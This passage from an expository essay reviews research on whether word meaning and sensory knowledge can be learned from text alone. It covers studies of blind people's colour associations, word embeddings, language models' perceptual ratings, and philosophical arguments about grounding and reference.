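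This is a strong objection to any account in which blind people just count the colour words next to an animal's name. It is weaker against a learner that takes in more of the context, because "Red Lion Hotel" usually appears among words about rooms and bookings, not manes and prey. Everyone in the exchange accepted that people can learn about appearance from language, but they disagreed over whether people mainly absorb patterns from it or reason from it. Ostarek and colleagues thought that learning from descriptions and learning by inference were too intertwined for either to be primary.

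### Why blue is cold

Colour associations are harder to infer from kinds, since nothing about what sort of thing blue is makes it cold. Saysani, Corballis and Corballis asked 12 congenitally blind people and 20 sighted people to rate nine colours on 17 seven-point scales, such as cold to hot, unripe to ripe and calm to angry. The blind participants varied more among themselves, but many of their associations resembled those of sighted people. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan later looked for the same associations in word embeddings in *How do blind people know that blue is cold?* (2021).

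They adapted a method that Grand, Fedorenko and colleagues had developed. Subtracting the embedding for "cold" from the embedding for "hot" gives a direction that runs from cold to hot. The method then measures how far the embedding for a colour points along it:

$$\cos(\text{hot} - \text{cold},\ \text{blue}) = \frac{(\text{hot} - \text{cold}) \cdot \text{blue}}{\lVert \text{hot} - \text{cold} \rVert \, \lVert \text{blue} \rVert}$$

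The double bars stand for the length of a vector. A positive result puts the colour towards the hot end, and a negative one puts it towards the cold end.

The real embeddings had 300 numbers for each word, but two invented numbers are enough to show the calculation. Suppose "hot" is (1, 0), "cold" is (0, 1), "blue" is (0.2, 0.9) and "red" is (0.9, 0.3). Then hot minus cold is (1, −1), which has a length of about 1.41. For blue, the top of the fraction is 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 and the length is about 0.92, so the result is −0.7 / (1.41 × 0.92), or about −0.54. Because this is negative, blue is closer to cold than to hot. For red, the top is 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 and the length is about 0.95, which gives about 0.45, so red is closer to hot.

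The researchers did this for every colour and scale and tested how well the results predicted people's ratings. With embeddings from a collection of American fiction, when the projection rose by one standard deviation, the predicted rating rose by 0.68 of a standard deviation for sighted raters and 0.46 for blind raters. The effects were still 0.58 and 0.37 after the researchers adjusted for direct associations between words, in case a few obvious pairs had produced much of the result. For example, 18% of people answer "green" when they hear "unripe" in a word association task.

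Fiction worked better than the other texts, even though the collection of subtitles was about 50% larger and the collection of web pages was roughly ten times larger. Transcripts of speech, mostly from news shows and talk radio, did worst. Van Paridon and colleagues suggest that fiction has more expressions in which characters turn blue with cold, green with jealousy or red with anger.

A later analysis by van Paridon and Lupyan, in *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, increased the number of sighted raters to 150 and found smaller effects, 0.40 for sighted people and 0.33 for blind people. Many of the new raters were students who did the task online, and one such group agreed with one another less than the original sighted raters had. The blind raters were the same 12 people as before, so their lower figure must come from the change in the analysis. The evidence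 about blind people still comes from a very small group.

Even so, the blind people's ratings are much better evidence for learning from language than the sighted people's. Sighted people may have seen glowing embers and blue ice, then written books that reflect what they saw.

If people pick up these associations from fiction, those who read more of it might match the fiction embeddings more closely. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan checked this by asking 100 students how many hours a week they read and testing how many authors' names they recognised, a common indirect measure of reading. They found no detectable link between either measure and how closely the students matched the embeddings. Their explanation is that students at one university already share so much language and culture that extra reading adds little. That is possible, but the students were also sighted and had other ways to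 learn what goes with blue. Running the same test with blind readers would be more informative.

### Which sentences carry the association

The researchers removed every sentence that put a colour and an adjective together, such as "His lips were blue with cold", from the fiction collection, since such sentences seem a likely source of the association between the two. They then trained new embeddings on what was left. The new embeddings predicted people's ratings about as well as the old ones.

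They then tested indirect links. In one version, they removed sentences containing any of the ten words closest in meaning to each word of interest, such as "snow" for "cold". In another, they asked 100 students to name things that fitted both a colour and an adjective, such as red and fast, and removed sentences containing answers that at least two students had given. There were only 242 such answers, including "ice" for blue and cold. Both removals weakened the predictions, and removing the students' answers weakened them sharply.

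Removing the direct pairings cut 1% of the text, removing the words close in meaning cut 80%, and removing the students' answers cut 31%. The first result is informative despite the small cut, because the researchers removed all the direct pairings and the embeddings still worked. The other two are harder to interpret, since embeddings also tend to get worse with less text. The amount of text cannot be the whole explanation, because the 31% cut did more damage than the 80% cut. But neither paper describes removing a random 31% of the sentences, which would have shown how much of the damage came from losing those particular words.

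Van Paridon and Lupyan also traced the effect of single sentences. They modified word2vec to record where "blue" stood between "cold" and "hot" after each training sentence, then ranked the sentences by how far each had moved it towards its final position. One of the most influential, about cold seaside air that smelled of fish and pine, did not contain the word "blue". Among the top 1,000 sentences, "cold" appeared 447 times, "hot" 326 times and "blue" 303 times. All 1,000 contained at least one of the three words, and only a few contained more than one.

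Part of this follows from how word2vec works, since a sentence with none of the three words does not change their embeddings and so could not have been on the list. The scarcity of sentences with two of the words is more informative, and it fits the removal tests. The distribution of the linking words that students had supplied also fits those tests. The most influential 1% of sentences contained between 2% and 6% of these words, depending on the colour, compared with 1% if the words had been spread evenly. "Blue" and "cold" seem to become associated largely through second-order co-occurrence, meaning that both appear with words like "ice".

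These experiments show how a program can learn that blue is cold without being able to reason explicitly, but not how blind people learn it. A person who has heard that ice is cold and looks blue could absorb the connection gradually, or could work it out when asked by thinking of ice.

### Language models and the reasons for colours

Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan (2025), in *Learning about color from language*, extended this work to an LLM, GPT-4, and found that the embeddings from fiction predicted people's associations better. This agrees with the earlier finding that more text does not guarantee a closer match and that the kind of text matters a great deal. The result does not mean that GPT-4 had learned little about colour, as *Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* reports a strong correlation between GPT-4's ratings and people's, though it treats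 GPT-4 as a model of language and vision together. GPT-4 is also several generations old.

Marina Bedny's group has developed the case for inference. In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked 19 congenitally blind and 59 sighted adults how many colours various objects were likely to have. The 60 objects came in pairs of similar shape, and in each pair, having many colours would help one object do its job but would be useless or distracting in the other. For instance, a fairy-tale book was paired with an instruction manual, and fruit sweets with mild painkillers.

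Blind and sighted people both estimated more colours for objects that benefit from having many, and the difference was about the same size in each group. Another 20 people had rated how much each object would benefit from having many colours, and their ratings correlated at 0.84 with the sighted group's estimates and at 0.82 with the blind group's. But the groups explained their estimates differently. A sighted participant said that the fairy-tale books at home were colourful, while a blind participant said that colours "grab a kid's attention". The researchers take this as evidence that blind people reason from what an object's maker intended.

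A text-only version of GPT-4 did the same task and showed an effect of similar size. Its estimates had an average correlation of 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted individuals, lower than the 0.59 between blind individuals and a sighted reference group. Its estimated differences within pairs correlated with the blind group's at 0.60, but not significantly with the sighted group's. Text therefore contains enough information to produce much of the human pattern. Hauptman and colleagues leave open whether GPT-4 has anything like a causal model of why objects have colours or relies on its memory of a vast amount of text.

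GPT-4's explanations can't settle this. It justified its answer about instruction manuals by referring to "most I've seen", although it had never seen one. The participants' explanations are better evidence, but they came after the estimates, and people can find reasons for an answer they reached some other way. The objects were also familiar, so someone who had often heard about colourful children's books could answer without thinking about what publishers intend. Invented objects make a cleaner test, because nobody could have heard them described.

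Other comparisons give some support to each side. Akshi, Pernell and colleagues (2024), also in Bedny's group, described scenes in which someone glances or stares at an object from various distances, and asked how likely the person was to see it, with similar questions about hearing. Blind and sighted people gave highly consistent answers, which correlated highly with those of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although both models underestimated how well people perceive things. *Visual experience modulates the sensitivity to the distributional history of words* supports the word-pattern side, concluding that blind people rely more than sighted people on the contexts in which words occur. But in the colour studies, embeddings predicted sighted people's ratings better than blind people's. Both findings can be true, because sighted people wrote most of the text and their ratings could match it even if they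 hadn't learned from it.

Bedny's group has since considered its research on blindness in light of LLMs, and congenital blindness came up when Lupyan and the psychologist Mike Frank discussed such models on the podcast Many Minds (2026). According to Hauptman and colleagues, text-only GPT-4 answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls, although some smaller models follow word frequencies and call bananas green. Blind people learn such facts less reliably. In one study, only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow, although most blind people know that school buses are. Yet blind and sighted people agree that two stop signs are more likely to be the same colour than two cars. If blind people relied mainly on remembered descriptions, it would be odd for them to know this but not the colour of a banana. Understanding what a stop sign is for would explain their answer,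 and they could have learned that from language too.

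## The case that meaning needs more than text

Critics argue that a text-only model could get every fact about bananas right and still not mean anything by the word. A blind person who says that bananas are yellow has handled and eaten them, and usually has some reason for mentioning them. The model has never touched anything, and critics doubt that it has reasons for what it writes.

### Form without intent

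The computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller made the best-known version of this argument in 2020. By "form" they mean the observable part of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and what people use them to convey:

$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, so each member of $M$ pairs an expression with an intent. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Someone who says "Open the window" wants something done to a window, which is not a piece of language. A collection of texts contains only expressions, and Bender and Koller conclude that nobody could learn the relation from expressions alone.

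They illustrate this with two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an underwater cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns the patterns in their messages without ever seeing the islands. It then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of them. Small talk goes well until the other person, facing an angry bear, asks how to make a weapon from some sticks. The octopus cannot help because it has no idea what bears or sticks are.

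The octopus thought experiment has held up badly as a prediction about LLMs. Current chatbots give sensible advice about bears and sticks because they have learned from far more text about both than the octopus ever intercepted. This doesn't refute the argument's definition of meaning, under which a system without communicative intents would still mean nothing by its advice. But texts also contain a lot of evidence about intent. "Open the window, it's stifling in here" gives both a request and the speaker's reason for it, and representing reasons can help a model predict such sentences well.

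In 2021 Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues called LLMs "stochastic parrots" because they string words together according to how likely the combinations are, without reference to meaning. They argued that readers then supply the meaning, as they do with text from a person. Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna kept to this position in their 2025 book *The AI Con*. If readers supply the meaning, fluent conversation is not proof of understanding, but this does not show that understanding is absent. In a talk at the 2023 conference The Philosophy of Deep Learning, Nuhu Osman Attah argued that some of the main arguments that LLMs lack real linguistic competence because they lack intentions are severely flawed, though LLMs may lack it for other reasons.

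### Reference, experience and intention

People who say that LLMs lack grounding may mean that the models' words do not refer to anything, that the models have no sensory experience, or that they do not intend to communicate. Reference, sensory experience and intent to communicate can each occur without one of the others. A woman blind from birth can refer to the colour red and intend to tell someone about it without ever having seen it. A camera that labels photographs takes in light but does not intend to communicate. Someone who repeats a foreign phrase to please a host intends to communicate, but may not know what the words refer to.

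Lake and Murphy drew mainly on psychology. They listed abilities that depend on people's knowledge of words: describing what they see, choosing words that serve their goals, following instructions, understanding new combinations of concepts, and changing their beliefs based on what others tell them. They argued that models trained on text were too weakly connected to perception, goals and beliefs to explain these abilities.

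LLMs have since become good at following instructions and interpreting new combinations, so these abilities no longer separate people from machines as clearly. Perception and goals are harder cases. A text-only model can explain how to describe a sunset, but it cannot look at one and describe it. Lake and Murphy are right that a theory of human word meaning has to explain how people describe what they see, but it does not follow that a system must be able to do this to know what "democracy" means.

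### The New York debate

On 24 March 2023 the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness held a public debate, *Do language models need sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?* The AI researcher Yann LeCun, Brenden Lake and the philosopher Jacob Browning argued that they do. Lupyan argued that they do not, alongside the philosopher David Chalmers and Ellie Pavlick, who studies language models.

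In their 2022 essay *AI and the Limits of Language*, LeCun and Browning argued that most human knowledge is not linguistic, and that language conveys only a small, compressed part of it. Lupyan agrees that language compresses knowledge of the world, but disagrees about how much of that knowledge a learner can recover from language.

The slides of Chalmers (2023), *do language models require sensory grounding for meaning and understanding?*, begin with a thought experiment about a person. The medieval philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created fully formed and floating in space, with no sensations, and thought this man would still know that he existed. Others have added that he could think about mathematics and form hypotheses about the outside world. If so, some thinking does not need the senses. Chalmers accepted that a being without senses could not fully understand redness or how to ride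 a bicycle, and he applied the same limits to LLMs.

The floating man helps less with the question of learning, because Avicenna gives him a complete human mind from the start and an untrained network has nothing comparable. Chalmers's other evidence is more relevant. Before LLMs, he would have expected training on images as well as text to improve reasoning in general. By 2023, adding images seemed to give a small boost on some text-only tasks and none on others.

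He also distinguished behaving as if one understands from experiencing understanding. Current models might show the behavior without having the experience, and he thought any further question about whether they "really" understand is partly about what the word means.

### Lupyan's reasons

Lupyan explained his own view in *BI 164 Gary Lupyan* (2023), a Brain Inspired podcast interview released eight days after the debate. LLMs had made him realize, to his surprise, how much perceptual information language seems to contain, and he now thought embodiment was less central than he had believed. He found it strange to suppose that words have no meaning without grounding, but that meaning "magically appears" once a system has a little grounding.

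Harnad can already answer this, because in his account grounding can spread from a few words to many others, as in his zebra example. Lupyan's better argument concerns words that would be hard to ground this way. He described exercises in which his group removed either the most concrete or the most abstract words from a passage. Readers lost some details when the concrete words were missing, but they could no longer tell what the passage was about when the abstract words were missing, even though the group had removed only content words, not words like "the". Lupyan concluded that the relations between words contain a great deal of real meaning.

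Critics often say that LLMs succeed only because people with bodies wrote the text they learn from. Lupyan called this point sterile, since people also learn from language that other people with bodies produced. He is right that the point does not explain away what a model has learned. But the comparison is uneven, because every human learner also has a body. Even someone blind from birth knows from experience what near, heavy or warm things are like, and can use this to interpret what others say.

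In 2023, Lupyan firmly rejected the requirement for sensory experience but accepted that models lacked something related to intention. He told Brain Inspired that people have goals, change the world and "make meaning" in a way that models responding to prompts do not. Developers have since turned LLMs into agents that carry out long tasks, which narrows this difference, although people still usually set the goals. Lupyan also expected that models learning only from one another's text would mostly reinforce existing biases, because nothing new would come in from outside. When asked whether understanding requires life, he said he didn't know.

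### Comparing tones, colours and tastes

In *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (2023), Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues tested how much of the structure of perception LLMs had learned. They gave three OpenAI models pairs of stimuli described in symbols, such as the codes that specify colours on web pages, and asked how similar the two would be. Each prompt included three human ratings as examples. The researchers averaged ten answers for each pair and compared the averages with human data on pitch, loudness, colour, consonants, taste and the timbre of musical instruments.

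GPT-4's ratings for pitch correlated with people's at 0.92. Correlations were also high for loudness and colour, and even GPT-3, which was trained only on text, stayed above 0.6 on all three. The highest correlation for consonants was 0.57, for taste 0.54 and for timbre 0.42. The figure for consonants is better than it looks, because the ratings from two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.46.

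The ratings for pitch also reproduced a peculiarity of human hearing. Musicians measure pitch in semitones, which depend on frequency $f$ as follows:

$$p = 12 \log_2 \frac{f}{440} + 69$$

Doubling a tone's frequency raises it by 12 semitones, or one octave. Western listeners tend to hear tones an octave apart as more alike than tones slightly closer together, and the models' ratings jumped at exactly 12 semitones. But GPT-4 explained its ratings by mentioning octaves and frequency ratios, which any introduction to music theory covers. The model had learned from text how tones relate to one another, but the experiment did not test whether it could recognise a tone.

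In a second experiment, people and models chose among 15 colour names for each of 330 colours. On a measure where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means chance agreement, GPT-3 scored 0.39 against English speakers, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 and GPT-4 scored 0.59. Two groups of English speakers, tested in different ways, scored about 0.73 against each other. GPT-4 overused "turquoise", which was its most frequent choice for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people. When the researchers asked in Russian, GPT-4 separated dark blue from light blue, as Russian speakers do, although the colour codes were the same.

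### Ratings of bodily experience

The most direct evidence for a sensorimotor gap comes from *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2025). The study used existing human ratings of about 4,400 English words, from 829 people in one collection and 3,500 in another. Seven scales, such as how pleasant or exciting a word is, did not concern particular bodily experiences. Six measured how much people experience something through a given sense, and five measured how much they experience it through actions with a given part of the body.

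GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM and Gemini rated the same words four times each. The first prompts produced objections that the models had no bodies, so the researchers asked how much "human beings" experience each thing. They then compared each model's agreement with individual people against people's agreement with one another. The table gives the number of scales on which each model's agreement was not detectably lower.

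| Model | Images in training | Non-sensorimotor (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Motor (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The two text-only models fell short of people on every sensory and motor scale. Xu and colleagues also compared the overall arrangement of the words, since "pasta" should be closer to "noodles" than to "roses" even if all three smell strong. For the OpenAI models, agreement with people was only 0.13 standard deviations lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but 1.87 lower on the motor scales. For the Google models, both gaps were more than two standard deviations.

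Xu and colleagues offer two explanations for the motor gap. People may seldom write about how they move, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If people seldom write about it, text could still contain small amounts of the information, and a stronger learner might find it. Xu and colleagues allow that, in the limit, a system could assemble multimodal knowledge from language alone, though they consider this a very inefficient way to learn. Lupyan holds a similar view of what text contains, and disagrees with them more about whether people could learn this way.

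The title *Large language models without grounding* is a strong claim to base on two text-only models from 2023. *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025) found that larger models generally gave ratings more like people's, and that only GPT-3.5's ratings did not broadly follow the human pattern. GPT-3.5 may therefore be a poor guide to what a text-only model can do.

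### The problem of models trained on images

If GPT-4 accurately describes how people experience velvet, it may have learned to do so from text, pictures or both, so its success cannot show what text alone teaches. Images might also teach a model about more than how things look. For example, photographs of people holding hammers might teach it about hands. Most leading models now train on images, so the strongest systems are often the least useful for studying what can be learned from text alone.

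Old text-only models have the opposite weakness, since GPT-3.5 may have failed to learn information that was in its training text. In 2019, Lupyan and Lewis's embeddings could not complete an analogy about lions and wolves, but few people would now take that failure as a limit on what can be learned from text.

Xu and colleagues tried to estimate the effect of images by comparing GPT-4 with GPT-3.5. GPT-4 had improved most on the scales that people's ratings linked most closely to vision. The strength of this link accounted for about 70% of the variation in improvement, compared with 26% for Gemini and PaLM. Marjieh and colleagues made a similar comparison but credited better training on text rather than images, because GPT-4's correlations with people had risen by 0.15 for colour but also by 0.16 for pitch and taste.

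Xu and colleagues acknowledge that these models differ in much more than image training. They also report that DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4 on their ratings. They take this as further evidence of a sensorimotor gap, but DeepSeek-V3 is a text model, so the result also weakens the case that GPT-4 owed its gains to pictures. A better experiment would train two models of the same design on the same text, give only one of them images, and repeat this at several sizes. If the text-only models stopped improving with size while the others continued, that would be good evidence of a limit to what models can learn from text alone.

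Asking for ratings may also underestimate what a model has learned. *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* (2025) found that telling a text-only LLM to "see" or "hear" what a caption describes brings its internal representations closer to those of models trained on images or sound. The effect resembles Lupyan's account of words as cues, though it shows only that the two kinds of model organise captions similarly. Anders Søgaard had reported at the 2023 conference that the representations in three text models and two vision models have similar structure.

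*Words that make SENSE* (2026) predicts the same 11 sensory and motor ratings for over 34,000 words from their embeddings. *How does fine-tuning improve sensorimotor representations in large language models?* (2026) trains LLMs on human ratings and tests them on Dutch words and on questions about perception. If this training improves the models, that would show that people can put the missing information into symbols, but not that they do so in ordinary writing. *The Grounding Gap* (2026) argues that LLMs anchor the meaning of abstract concepts differently from people, which would count somewhat against Lupyan because his case for language is strongest for abstract words.

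### Metaphor, space and action

People can also use what they know about colour in new ways. In *Statistical or Embodied?* (2025), Ethan Nadler, Lisa Aziz-Zadeh and colleagues compared how colour-seeing adults, colour-blind adults, painters and ChatGPT matched colours to words that have no established colour and interpreted familiar and new colour metaphors. Colour-blind and colour-seeing people gave very similar associations. ChatGPT's associations were consistent but differed considerably from both groups', and it often failed to give coherent answers when asked to reverse an association or explain a new metaphor. Painters were the most likely to draw on experience of colour when interpreting new metaphors.

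The painters' result fits the idea that handling pigments adds something that words do not. But painters also talk and read about colour more than most people, and people with a particular feeling for colour may be more likely to take up painting. The colour-blind group does not show the effect of language alone either, because most colour-blind people see some colours. ChatGPT's difficulties are evidence of a gap in that system, but weak evidence for a claim about text in general.

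Anna Ivanova, who contributed to Lupyan, Zettersten and colleagues' symposium *The role of language in human and machine intelligence*, and her own colleagues found a different kind of gap with a 2024 test called Elements of World Knowledge. It checks whether a model gives a higher probability to a sentence that fits a situation than to one that does not. For example, if someone facing a piano turns left, the piano should be on their right. All 20 open models they tested did worse than people. The models did best on social knowledge and worst on physical and spatial relations. They were small by current standards, and the rule about turning left is simple geometry that a text could include. Still, the pattern is roughly what one would expect if people write more about each other than about where things are.

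Benjamin Bergen, Lupyan's co-author on the 2016 paper about language and sensorimotor representations, is more cautious. In *Large Language Models are impressive but we still need grounding*, he describes giving people and LLMs the same tasks and measuring how much of the people's behaviour the models predict. The tasks concerned other people's beliefs, the actions that objects allow, and the situations that sentences describe. On each task, the models left some human behaviour unexplained. Bergen concludes that people use grounding, or "more accurately", something beyond statistical learning from language. The qualification matters because the unexplained behaviour could also come from reasoning or memory, or a better statistical learner than the ones he tested might predict it.

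### Reference without a body

None of these tests shows whether a model's word "snow" refers to snow. A model could match human ratings perfectly by predicting what people say, and a critic could still ask what connects its internal numbers to actual snow. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière take up this question in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, first posted in 2023. They separate reference from four other things called grounding, including sensorimotor experience, relations between words, and communication. They argue that reference is the one that matters for whether a model's representations are about the world.

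They draw on a family of theories that explain what a representation is about by its function. A heart's function is to pump blood because pumping kept hearts in existence over evolution. Likewise, an internal state can represent snow, even in a system without a body, if it carries information about snow and the system acquired or kept it because that information was useful.

The philosopher Patrick Butlin had used a similar theory to reach the opposite conclusion. He had argued that an LLM's only task is to deal with words, so the properties of skin itself are irrelevant to it and it cannot understand the word "skin". When he explained this argument at the 2023 conference, he was less confident in it.

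Coelho Mollo and Millière offer two replies. After text prediction, developers often train a model on people's preferences, and people prefer true answers. An internal state that tracks facts about skin may then persist because it is accurate. They also think prediction alone could be enough in some limited domains. For instance, a network trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello developed an internal record of the board, and changing that record changed the moves it predicted.

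The argument from preferences is weaker because people judge answers by reading text and reward those that seem true to them. It works better where something checks the answer against the world, as when a model's program has to run. Othello is also a favourable case, because the list of moves fully determines the board, whereas no collection of sentences determines the weather.

If Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument succeeds, it supports Lupyan's claim that a text-trained model does not need senses for its words to have meaning. It also implies that adding a camera would not be enough, since images reach a model as numbers and raise the same question about what those numbers represent. But the argument goes further than Lupyan's evidence, which concerns how much people and models can learn from words. However, Lupyan finds real meaning in the relations between words, while Coelho Mollo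 and Millière think these relations cannot secure reference by themselves. On their view, a model's words refer to the world only if training gave its internal states the function of tracking it.
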